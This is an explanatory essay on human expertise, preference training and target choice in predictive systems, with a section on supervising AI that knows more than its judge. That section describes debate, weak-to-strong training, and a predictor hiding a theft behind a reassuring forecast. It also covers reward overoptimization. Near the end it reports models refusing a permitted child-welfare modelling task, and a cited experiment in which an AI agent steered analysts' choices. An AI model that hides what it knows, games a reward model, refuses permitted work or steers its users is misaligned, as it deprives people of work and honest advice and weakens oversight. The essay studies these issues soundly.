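Comparing the average accuracy of experts and models doesn't show whether experts add anything. A doctor who is less accurate than a model overall may still have important information that the model wasn't given, such as that a patient takes blood thinners not listed in the record.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test that detects whether a doctor uses knowledge from outside the patient's record. The test pairs patients with identical records and swaps the doctor's decisions within each pair. If the decisions depended only on the record and on chance, a swap would be as likely to remove errors as to add them. If swaps across many pairs mostly add errors, the doctor must have been using something outside the record.

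They tried this on 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut. Doctors had to decide whom to admit to hospital, and the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score based on nine facts such as pulse and blood pressure, can help them. The researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine. The swap made no difference to the number of errors in 956 pairs, added errors in 42 and removed them in two. A fair coin tossed 44 times would produce such a one-sided result less than once in ten billion tries.

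Yet the doctors looked worse than the score when measured only by the share of correct decisions. They were right for 55% of patients, while admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right for 60%. The doctors were being cautious. They admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% turned out to need admission, and they missed very few who did.

Identical records are rare when a model uses many features, and no two X-rays are the same. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore group patients whom no model in a chosen class can tell apart. The class could be eight particular models or all decision trees below a certain size. Formally, a group *S* is indistinguishable if every model *f* in the class satisfies

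|Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y* | *X* in *S*)| ≤ α,

where *X* is the patient's record, *Y* is the outcome and α is a small tolerance. Cov stands for covariance, the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages. It is zero if a model's predictions are no higher, on average, for the patients in the group who are ill. Dividing all patients into such groups is a form of multicalibration. The test then asks whether an expert's opinion predicts outcomes inside a group, where the models no longer can.

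Suppose that every model in the class answers "ill" for a group of 100 patients, of whom 60 are ill. A constant answer has zero covariance with the outcome, so the group is indistinguishable. A doctor now gives an opinion on each patient:

| Doctor's opinion | Patients | Actually ill | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 60 | 48 | 0.8 |
| Not ill | 40 | 12 | 0.3 |

Without the doctor, the best forecast is 0.6 for everyone, which has a Brier score of 0.24. Forecasting 0.8 for the 60 patients the doctor thought were ill and 0.3 for the other 40 lowers the score to 0.18. The covariance between the doctor's opinion and illness is 0.48 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.12. Alur and colleagues prove that using the opinion this way beats every model in the class by at least four times the squared covariance, minus 2α. With α at zero, the guaranteed improvement is at least 0.0576, and the actual improvement is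 0.06. If 36 of the 60 patients and 24 of the other 40 had been ill, the share would have been 0.6 in both groups, and the doctor's opinion would not have improved the forecast.

The researchers applied the test to eight leading algorithms that read chest X-rays, using 500 images. For a collapsed lung, three radiologists did about as well as the algorithms overall. But all eight algorithms answered "yes" for 148 patients. In this group, the radiologists correctly cleared 42.9%, 47.6% and 19.0% of the patients without a collapsed lung, but missed 16.0%, 27.4% and 6.6% of those with one. Their answers were still more closely related to the truth than the algorithms' constant "yes". For two of the four other conditions tested, at least two of the three radiologists also outperformed the algorithms on a sizeable minority of patients.

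This probably overstates the radiologists' advantage somewhat. The comparison used yes-or-no answers, and the probabilities behind them might have separated some of the 148 patients. Five other radiologists set the "correct" answers by majority vote, and they may share habits with the three being tested. But the three saw only the X-ray, and a doctor who could examine the patient would know more.

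Adding expert judgment to every forecast may not make the forecasts significantly more accurate. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, divided the same emergency patients into seven groups that no small decision tree could split further. The doctors' decisions still carried information within these groups. But when the researchers used those decisions to adjust the forecasts for all patients, the mean squared error fell from 0.1442 to 0.1362, not a significant improvement.

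Using the doctors selectively worked better. One policy followed the doctors' judgement only in the group of patients where that judgement added the most, and automated the other 86% of decisions. It admitted 53.6% of the patients who could have gone home, while the doctors admitted 77.0%. But it also caught fewer of the patients who needed to be in hospital, 97.4% compared with 99.7%. Clinical guidelines call for at least 99%, so a hospital could not responsibly adopt this policy as it stands.

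These results suggest asking experts for their own opinion of the patient rather than of a model's output. The clinicians in the prostate cancer experiment never met the patients and saw only features the models already had, so they had little chance to contribute anything new.

### Human review as a legal duty

European law relies on human reviewers in two main places. One is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule by having an employee approve every score. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about the German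 credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, including many that score loan or job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be made aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The Act became law in August 2024 and gave most high-risk systems until 2 August 2026 to comply. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending that deadline to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

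In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the technology policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. He also argued that the policies give governments a reason to adopt flawed algorithms, and that they shift the blame for errors from agencies and developers to the front-line workers who are supposed to catch them. Green would require agencies to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision, and that the planned oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the system.

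Workplace evidence suggests that people can sometimes correct an algorithm's outputs, but less consistently than a general legal duty of review assumes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that judges rely too heavily on risk scores, and in Virginia the scores' influence declined over time. Lee and colleagues cite a study of child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white children were referred for investigation, and the workers reduced it to 9%. In another study, such workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. But Lee and colleagues also mention a reform in Kentucky under which judges overrode recommendations more harshly for Black defendants than for similar white ones.

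Another reply is that accuracy isn't the only reason to involve a person. Someone who is denied a loan or detained may be owed an explanation and an official who can answer for the decision. Alur and colleagues caution that their test does not measure these benefits. Green's objection still applies if the official has no real power to change the result.

To meet Green's demand for evidence, an agency could start with the swap test, which requires only past records, decisions and outcomes. The test is less suitable where a decision changes the outcome, as Alur and colleagues acknowledge. If a social worker correctly senses danger and an investigation then keeps the child safe, the data will show a warning followed by no harm, and the worker's good judgement will look like a mistake.

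## Which training methods for generative models still work?

Training on real outcomes works well for predictive systems because ordinary predictive models already learn that way. When raters cannot tell a better score from a worse one, preference training does not work well, and recent attempts to use it for forecasts have mostly replaced the raters with a measure of error. Researchers have proposed ways to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors, but these methods usually need more than a single number to work with.

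### How much one comparison reveals

In preference training, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers adjust a chatbot to score well on a reward model fitted to people's choices. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) describes how developers first train the chatbot on good sample answers and later penalise it for straying too far from that starting point.

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Each output has a score *r*, and a rater prefers output A to output B with probability

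P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

If two outputs have equal scores, raters have a 50% chance of preferring either one, and a gap of 1.10 gives the higher-scoring output a 75% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

The closer raters' accuracy is to 50%, the less information each choice provides. In this table, one bit is the information in an answer that settles a 50–50 question. The last column applies if raters make their mistakes independently.

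| Raters who pick the better output | Score gap | Bits per comparison | Raters needed for a majority to be right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.53 | 3 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.19 | 9 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.029 | about 65 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.007 | about 270 |
| 52% | 0.08 | 0.001 | about 1,700 |

A reward model pools choices about similar outputs, so 1,700 doctors don't all have to judge the same patient. But pooling helps little when each choice contains almost no information. If the clinicians who compared two survival models had picked the better one 52% of the time, their 216 choices would have contained about a quarter of a bit in total. More comparisons also don't remove a bias that the raters share.

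Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs directly. For a preferred output *w* and a rejected output *l*, the loss is

−ln σ(β[ln(π(*w*)/π₀(*w*)) − ln(π(*l*)/π₀(*l*))]),

where π is the probability that the model produces an output, π₀ is that probability before this training, β is a constant and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the change in an output's log-probability in place of its score. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that flipped labels can distort the result. With raters at 52%, nearly half the labels are flipped.

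The formula also assumes that the model could have produced either output. A chatbot samples its answers, so each has a probability, but a typical risk scorer always returns the same number for the same patient data.

### Ranking forecasts by their errors

The retailer JD.com got around this problem by treating each sales forecast as the centre of a normal distribution with a variance of 1. *TimeHF* (Qi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents the method as the first RLHF for time-series forecasting. The team collected 4,532 pairs, each with one forecast from the company's experts and one from a large forecasting model, and labelled the one closer to actual sales "good", so the labels did not depend on the experts' judgement of the forecasts. Elsewhere, the paper says the experts' forecasts came from small models that JD.com's analysts had built.

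This stage increased the model's accuracy advantage over JD.com's existing system from 10.98% to 14.77% overall, and from 9.46% to 29.51% for products that rarely sell. With standard DPO, the overall advantage was only 11.15%. JD.com has used the model since December 2024 to restock about 20,000 products.

*SynCast* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) applied preference training to rain forecasts for the next three hours. Its model generates several possible radar sequences, and a program compares them with the real radar to pick the best and worst images for each moment. The paper used two measures that often conflict. The critical success index (CSI) is hits divided by the total of hits, misses and false alarms, and the false alarm ratio is false alarms divided by all squares where the model forecast rain.

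Suppose rain falls on 100 squares of a map. One forecast correctly marks 60 of them and wrongly marks 40 others, while another correctly marks 80 and wrongly marks 80. The second has a better CSI (0.44 against 0.43) but a worse false alarm ratio (0.5 against 0.4). When Xu and colleagues trained on CSI alone, false alarms increased. They therefore trained the model first to reduce false alarms, and then to raise CSI under a constraint that preserved the earlier gain. On American radar data, the false alarm ratio fell from 0.526 to 0.505 and CSI rose from 0.242 to 0.251. People still had to decide how to balance missed rain against false alarms, but they did so once for the whole model instead of for each forecast.

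Research on "expert feedback" does not always involve human experts. In *Expert-Guided Forecast Editing for Time-Series Foundation Models*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested ratings and pairwise choices on 78 datasets, but a program produced them from the real future values. They left human experts to future work. In *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models*, Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2026) sort the ways of adapting large forecasting models into five families, none of which is preference training. For tables of patient records, Vallon and colleagues stopped at testing whether clinicians could do the ranking.

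Ranking by error is also unsafe for yes-or-no events. Suppose a patient's true chance of survival is 0.38, and two models forecast 0.38 and 0.31. The patient dies 62% of the time, and each time 0.31 is closer. A model trained on which forecast was closer would learn to prefer 0.31, and then 0 to 0.31. Using the size of the errors corrects this. The squared error of the 0.38 forecast is 0.092 lower when the patient lives and only 0.048 higher when the patient dies. On average it is 0.0049 lower, and after about 520 such patients its total would be lower 95% of the time.

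### Outcomes as rewards

A survival model trained on recorded deaths already learns from real outcomes, without human raters. Reinforcement learning is useful when gradient descent can't be applied directly to the loss. This happens when the model searches for news and writes out its reasoning before giving a probability, or when the score has no usable gradient, as with the critical success index (CSI).

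*Skillful and realistic precipitation forecasting with reinforced diffusion* (Sener, Avati and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train Apple's FitzRoy weather model. The model generates several rain maps for the same situation, and training makes the maps that score better against observed rain more likely. FitzRoy predicted extreme rain 19 hours before the Texas floods of July 2025, while a leading physics-based model predicted it poorly even six hours ahead. This compares whole systems, so it does not show how much reinforcement learning contributed. *Reinforcement-Aligned Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Discrete Tokens* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of reinforcement learning on forecasts of lasting spells of extreme heat and cold, and reports that it raised the critical success index (CSI) by only 0.00554.

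For language models that forecast public events, the reward is usually the negative Brier score. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 100,000 automatically generated ones. On 1,265 later questions, the average of seven forecasts from the trained model had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model and 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1. The market's prices did better than all three, at 0.151.

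*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also trained the search for evidence. Its model forecasts each question on several dates, each time looking up the news available by then. After training, its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on one set of questions from spring 2026 and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. These scores are not comparable with Turtel's because many of the questions have several possible answers, and the score adds up the squared errors for all of them. Further tests showed that the model had become better both at finding evidence and at turning it into probabilities.

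The way rewards are set and scaled affects the probabilities a model learns to give. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one gives a model no reason to say 70% instead of 99%, and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that it will produce overconfidence. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular training method, has a subtler problem. It has the model answer a question several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Ye and colleagues show that, with many answers per question, the division changes the target from the true probability *q*(*k*) of each outcome *k* to one proportional to *q*(*k*)/σ(*k*), where σ(*k*) is the spread of rewards when *k* happens.

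Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening and the model's answers all lie close to 0.9. The rewards are nine times as spread out when the event fails to happen as when it happens, so dividing the rewards by their spread shrinks the update from a miss ninefold relative to the update from a hit. This has the same effect as changing the odds from 9 to 1 to 81 to 1, and training pulls the forecasts towards 0.988. The distortion grows as the forecasts move, which pushes them even closer to 1.

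Turtel and colleagues saw this happen. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts fell in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and one gave a probability of exactly 0 that President Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event. Without the division, only 7.9% did, although the model sometimes produced gibberish.

The choice of proper scoring rule affects the results, even though all such rules favour honest probabilities in theory. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), training on the Brier score gave the best Brier score, and training on the logarithmic score gave the best calibration.

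### Where outcomes run out

Outcomes can take too long to arrive. If a model predicts ten-year survival for patients treated in 2026, the outcomes will not be complete until 2036, by which time treatment may have changed. Training on old questions is faster, but a language model's earlier training data may contain the answers. Xu and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, and add that a reward based on a single outcome can teach a model to produce reasoning that merely rationalises that outcome. Ye and colleagues avoided leaked answers by training only on events that happened after the public release of their starting model.

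Rare events provide little training signal. If the true risk of a disaster is 0.002 and a model predicts 0.001, it underestimates the risk by half, but its expected Brier score is only one millionth worse.

Some outcomes are never observed, such as whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid. *Narrow Decision Models* describes a similar case, in which an office sends a message to one department and learns only whether that department was the right one. A model can still learn from this feedback if it samples a department *a* from its own predicted probabilities *p*ₐ and receives the reward *c*ₐ − *p*ₐ, where *c*ₐ is 1 if the choice was right and 0 if not. The expected update is the sum of (*c*ₐ − *p*ₐ)∇*p*ₐ over all departments, which is half the step that would reduce the Brier score if every answer were known. But the method works only if the model sometimes tries options to which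 it assigns low probability, so a lender would have to grant some loans it expects not to be repaid.

### Supervising a system that knows more than its judge

When outcomes are missing, people might still judge a system with help. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a human decides who is right. They hoped people would find it easier to judge a flaw that someone else points out than to find it themselves. Their experiment used an image classifier as the judge and showed it only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters took turns choosing the pixels.

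Debate requires evidence that a judge can check piece by piece, though it does not strictly require language. It has worked well on reading questions, where the debaters can quote a passage that the judge cannot otherwise see. If two debaters disagreed about whether a patient's risk score should be 0.31 or 0.38, one could point to the patient's cancer stage and the other to the patient's age. Both facts would be true, and the judge would still face the original difficulty of weighing them. A risk scorer also cannot argue, so another system would have to argue for it, and that system could make a persuasive case that does not match how the scorer arrived at the score.

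Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a strong model on labels produced by a weak model (*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, 2026) and does not rely on arguments. The weak model stands in for people supervising a system more capable than they are. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, their best method brought GPT-4's performance close to GPT-3.5's and well above its supervisor's.

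A predictive model can outdo its labels in the same way if the errors are random. Suppose everyone with certain symptoms is ill, and doctors mislabel 20% of patients at random. About 80% of the patients with those symptoms will be labelled "ill", so a model that predicts the most common label will be right about all of them. But if the doctors consistently miss the disease in women, the model will learn to miss it in women too. GPT-4 could do better partly because it had already learned a great deal from other text, whereas a small ensemble of decision trees trained from scratch has no such knowledge.

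The third proposal is specifically about predictors. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagine an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what the security camera will show. If a thief stole the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, the AI could correctly predict a reassuring image even though its internal calculations represented the theft. Christiano and colleagues ask how to train a "reporter" that translates those internal states into a truthful answer about whether the diamond is still there.

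People can label only the cases they understand. In those cases, a reporter that outputs what the predictor represents gives the same answers as one that outputs what a human would conclude from the image, so training on those labels cannot distinguish them. A hospital could face a milder form of this problem. A model trained to predict recorded diagnoses might internally represent that a patient has a disease doctors tend to overlook, and still correctly predict that nobody will record it.

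Eliciting latent knowledge uses a reporter to extract answers from a predictor's internal states, so the predictor doesn't have to generate text, but its internal states must contain the answer. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) found that simple probes could often recover the right answer from models trained to give wrong ones. A nine-item bedside score has no comparable internal states to probe. The approach is at least conceivable for a large neural network that reads scans or records, though checking the reporter would still require trustworthy labels.

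### The reward model is a scorer too

A reward model is a predictive system that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, such as 2.3. Nobody can check these numbers one at a time, because a single score has no meaning alone. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, adding 10 to every score changes none of the predicted choices. Developers can only test the model's calibration, as with risk scores, by checking many pairs. For example, they can check whether raters prefer the higher-scoring answer 75% of the time when the scores differ by 1.10.

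In *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025), automatic scores matched human choices in only about 68% of 5,200 pairs. Where the two disagreed, training on the automatic labels worked better than training on the human ones, so the human choices were not a fully reliable standard either. Results also depend heavily on the test. Reward models score about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* than on the original RewardBench (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025).

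Optimizing hard against a reward model makes its errors worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used one large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller ones on its labels. As they selected more aggressively for answers that a smaller model scored highly, the large model's score first rose and then fell, following the curve *d*(α − β*d*). Here *d* measures how far the answers have moved from the original model's, and α and β are constants. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, for example, the large model's score peaks at 2.5 when *d* is 5 and returns to zero when *d* is 10.

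Measures of forecast quality can cause similar trouble, as the extra false alarms in the *SynCast* rain forecasts show. In another case, Le and colleagues edited forecasts of moving atoms to reduce the share of physically implausible bonds. The share fell by 34%, but the forecasts were further from the atoms' real paths. Le and colleagues accept this because the real path is only one of many possible paths. Whether the trade is good depends on what the forecast is for.

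### Imitating people or stating requirements

Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* that developers rely too much on human behaviour. They call alignment "empirical" if it targets observed behaviour, such as raters' choices, and "prescriptive" if it targets rules stated in advance. They oppose empirical alignment before deployment unless it is strictly necessary, because it builds the raters' biases into the model, where they are hard to separate from everything else it has learned.

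Rodemann and colleagues draw their main argument from survey statistics. Raters may differ from the people a system will affect, decline to answer, or favour whichever option they see first, and a larger sample fixes none of this. Almost everyone also accepts that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, but in experiments people with the first two preferences often choose C over A. Rodemann and colleagues would apply the rule from the start, inferring the third preference instead of asking for it.

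Preference training already fits consistent scores to inconsistent choices. If raters choose A over B, B over C and C over A 60% of the time each, no set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce the cycle, and the best fit gives all three the same score. The reward model is consistent, but it loses the information in those choices.

Rodemann and colleagues' experiment is weaker than their statistical argument. They compared two ways of generating text from the same model. One scored higher on similarity to human writing, and the other scored higher on a formula that rewards coherence and variety. Human evaluators preferred the second, choosing it 66% of the time for coherence and 59% for fluency. This is a reason not to assume that readers prefer text that more closely imitates human writing. But the evaluators' choices are themselves observed human behaviour, so the experiment relies on the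 kind of evidence that the researchers warn against.

There are also arguments for training on human feedback instead of prescribed rules. Human feedback has made small language models more useful than much larger ones, and for many tasks nobody can write down the rules. A prescribed rule can also be wrong, and someone has to choose it.

These objections are weaker for many predictive systems. Doctors who cannot choose between survival probabilities of 0.31 and 0.38 can readily agree that a later cancer stage should not raise predicted survival, and a computer can enforce that rule for every patient. Such rules narrow the set of acceptable models, but the scores still have to come from data.

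Training on survival falls outside the distinction, because a death from cancer is neither a rule nor a human choice. Many other labels that look like outcomes record human decisions. Amazon's tool learned from past hiring, and the admissions models learned from a university's past decisions. Models like these imitate people even though no rater compared two of their outputs.

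## Is the system predicting the right quantity?

Choosing what to predict is the main outer alignment problem for predictive systems, and a model that predicts the wrong quantity can still score well on every test of accuracy. The target may be a poor proxy for the goal. Labels may exist only for people selected by past decisions. The data may show how people fared under current practice, when the decision depends on how they would have fared without help. The Brier score and multicalibration cannot detect these errors, because both measure predictions against the recorded labels.

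### When cost stood in for health

The best-known case is an algorithm that American health systems use to find patients for "care management" programmes, which offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients at one large hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the next year. The hospital automatically marked patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

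At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score. But the scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

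The two findings are consistent because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and doctors' differing perceptions of Black patients. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically marked patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

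They also trained three new models in the same way, each to predict a different target. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

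Each model did best on its own target and reasonably well on the others, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have had little reason to worry about the choice of target. But the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the third.

Human review corrected very little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have made that share 26.9%.

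The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health and cost, keeping the same data and training process. With the new target, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

The new target is still a proxy, because a chronic condition enters the records only if a doctor diagnoses it. People with poor access to care may therefore look healthier than they are. Predicting cost made some sense, since saving money was one of the programme's aims, but it was a mistake to treat predicted cost as a measure of need.

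Replacing the target was possible because the hospital also had diagnoses and blood tests. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) lists cases where no such alternative exists. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use before trial, predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, but many crimes never lead to an arrest, and arrests depend partly on where police patrol. The child welfare algorithm in Allegheny County uses foster care placements and repeated reports to the authorities as proxies for child maltreatment. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) recommends that developers consider such gaps before building anything. It uses the social science concept of validity, which means that a measure captures what it is supposed to capture, to form questions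 for developers to discuss and record their answers to.

### Labels that exist only for some people

Alur and colleagues use the term "selective labels problem" for cases where past human decisions leave some outcomes unobserved, such as whether rejected loan applicants would have repaid. Wang and colleagues find this problem at Upstart, a lending company whose model has repayment data only for people who received loans, and at HireVue, whose hiring models learn from people a company has already hired.

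Suppose 1,000 people without a regular income apply for loans. A loan officer interviews them all and lends to the 100 who seem most reliable, of whom 90 repay. If the data contain nothing about the interviews, a model trained on these loans will give people without a regular income a 0.9 chance of repaying. But perhaps only 500 of the 1,000 would have repaid. In that case, a lender that replaces the officer with the model and approves everyone will get 500 defaults instead of the 100 it expected.

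Testing the model on held-out loans would not reveal the problem, because the officer chose those borrowers too and the model is perfectly calibrated on them. The lender could grant some loans it would normally refuse, or look for outcomes from a more lenient lender with similar applicants.

### Risk under current practice and risk without help

Sometimes every person has a recorded outcome, but that outcome followed a different decision from the one being considered. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital model that rated patients with asthma as lower-risk than others. Doctors had been sending these patients to intensive care more often, and the better care there reduced their risk.

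Here is an invented version with 2,000 patients:

| | Asthma | No asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sent to intensive care | 900 | 100 |
| Risk of death in intensive care | 5% | 4% |
| Risk of death on an ordinary ward | 20% | 10% |
| Recorded deaths | 45 + 20 = 65 | 4 + 90 = 94 |

A model trained on the recorded deaths predicts a 6.5% risk of death for patients with asthma and 9.4% for the others. Both forecasts are correct if doctors keep treating patients as before. But suppose the hospital uses the scores to fill the same 1,000 places in intensive care. Everyone without asthma gets a place and 40 die, while everyone with asthma goes to the ward and 200 die. That is 240 deaths, compared with 159 under the old practice and 150 if all the patients with asthma had gone to intensive care.

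The model learned E[*Y* | *X*], the average outcome *Y* among patients with features *X*, whatever treatment they received. The hospital needed E[*Y*(0) | *X*], where *Y*(0) is the outcome a patient would have without intensive care. This second target is called counterfactual, because for treated patients nobody ever observes it. Under certain assumptions,

E[*Y*(0) | *X*] = E[*Y* | *X*, *T* = 0],

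where *T* is 0 for patients who stayed on the ward. The hospital can then train only on those patients. Of the 100 with asthma, 20 died, and of the 900 without it, 90 died, which gives the correct risks of 20% and 10%.

One assumption is that, among patients with the same recorded features, the doctors' choice was unrelated to how a patient would have fared on the ward. If doctors kept only the mildest asthma cases there, perhaps eight of the 100 would have died. The model would then learn a risk of 8% and still rank patients with asthma as lower risk than those without it. Nobody can tell from the data alone whether this has happened, so someone has to know how the doctors chose. The other main assumption is that some patients of every kind stayed on the ward. If all the patients with asthma had gone to intensive care, the records would contain no evidence of how they fare without it.

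The lender's problem has the same mathematical form, but its missing outcomes show up as blanks. The error is easier to overlook in the hospital's data because every row is complete.

Even a correct estimate of each person's risk without help does not show who would benefit most from help. Wang and colleagues note that extra support would help a failing student more than one who is likely to drop out because of a planned move to another city. In the hospital example, intensive care lowers the risk by 15 percentage points for patients with asthma and by six for the others, so ranking by risk and ranking by benefit happen to agree. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems assume that the two rankings agree when they offer extra care to the patients with the greatest needs.

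### Can language models choose the target?

Analysts increasingly use language models to write prediction code, and may let them choose the target. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to build risk models predicting which children would be reported to the authorities again, how much patients' health care would cost and how much jobseekers would earn. In each case, the right target was the outcome without an intervention (an investigation, a care programme or job training), but the data included both people who had received the intervention and people who had not.

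All seven versions of the prompt described the task and the variables and included ten rows of data. One added nothing else. Three also explained in plain language how the intervention affects outcomes and when someone would use the predictions. One of these three left the target implicit, and the other two made it increasingly explicit. A fifth version gave the target in mathematical notation with the main assumption, and a sixth included an instruction to train only on people who had not received the intervention. The full specification combined the formal target, the assumption and the procedure. Zhang and Coston called code "target-aligned" if it used a valid method, such as training only on untreated people. A language model graded the 9,240 responses, and in one check it agreed with a human grader on 104 of 105.

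| Prompt | Models | Child welfare | Health care | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task and data only | Initial six | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Task and data only | Newer five | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Context, target implicit | Initial six | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Context, target implicit | Newer five | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Full specification | Initial six | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Full specification | Newer five | 100% | 100% | 100% |

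Given only the context, the newer models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, wrote target-aligned code in 448 of 450 responses. Without the context, in 57% of their child-welfare responses, they wrote that past decisions had affected the outcomes but did not account for this in their code. Most of these responses included a warning. Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did best on the employment dataset because it is famous in research on causal effects.

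The result is encouraging for analysts who already know how past decisions affected the data, since a few plain sentences are enough, but those who don't know this may not think to write them. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment at Anthropic in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour.

Target-aligned code also solves only one of the problems in this section. The health-care task used a synthetic version of Obermeyer and colleagues' data and kept cost as the target, so a model could get full marks while using the proxy that caused the original bias. When the prompt told the newer models to train only on untreated people, only 21% of their responses mentioned an assumption behind this method.

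### The case against predictive optimization

In 44 responses, two of the initial models raised ethical concerns and refused to build the child-welfare model. Wang and colleagues doubt that developers should build most such systems either. They use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict an individual's future and make a decision about that person on the basis of the prediction. A college that admits applicants by their predicted first-year grades is an example. A model that imitates admissions officers' past decisions is not, and neither is one that predicts crime by district. The argument has five steps:

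1. The public has accepted these systems because developers promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency. Keeping these promises is the least a system must do to be legitimate.
2. Seven flaws undermine the promises. Good predictions may not lead to good decisions, targets differ from goals, training data differ from the place of use, social outcomes are hard to predict, error rates differ between groups, people cannot effectively appeal, and people game the system.
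3. The flaws come from steps that every such system requires, so new systems will probably have them too.
4. Technical fixes cannot remove the flaws without giving up what made the approach attractive.
5. Developers should therefore have to justify each system before using it, instead of critics having to prove that it does harm.

Real systems and proposals have had these flaws. Epic, a health software company, said its tool for predicting sepsis had an AUC of at least 0.76, but a 2021 study found 0.63. A proposal to give donor kidneys to the patients who would live longest with them was not adopted, partly because it would have rewarded people for letting their kidneys fail young.

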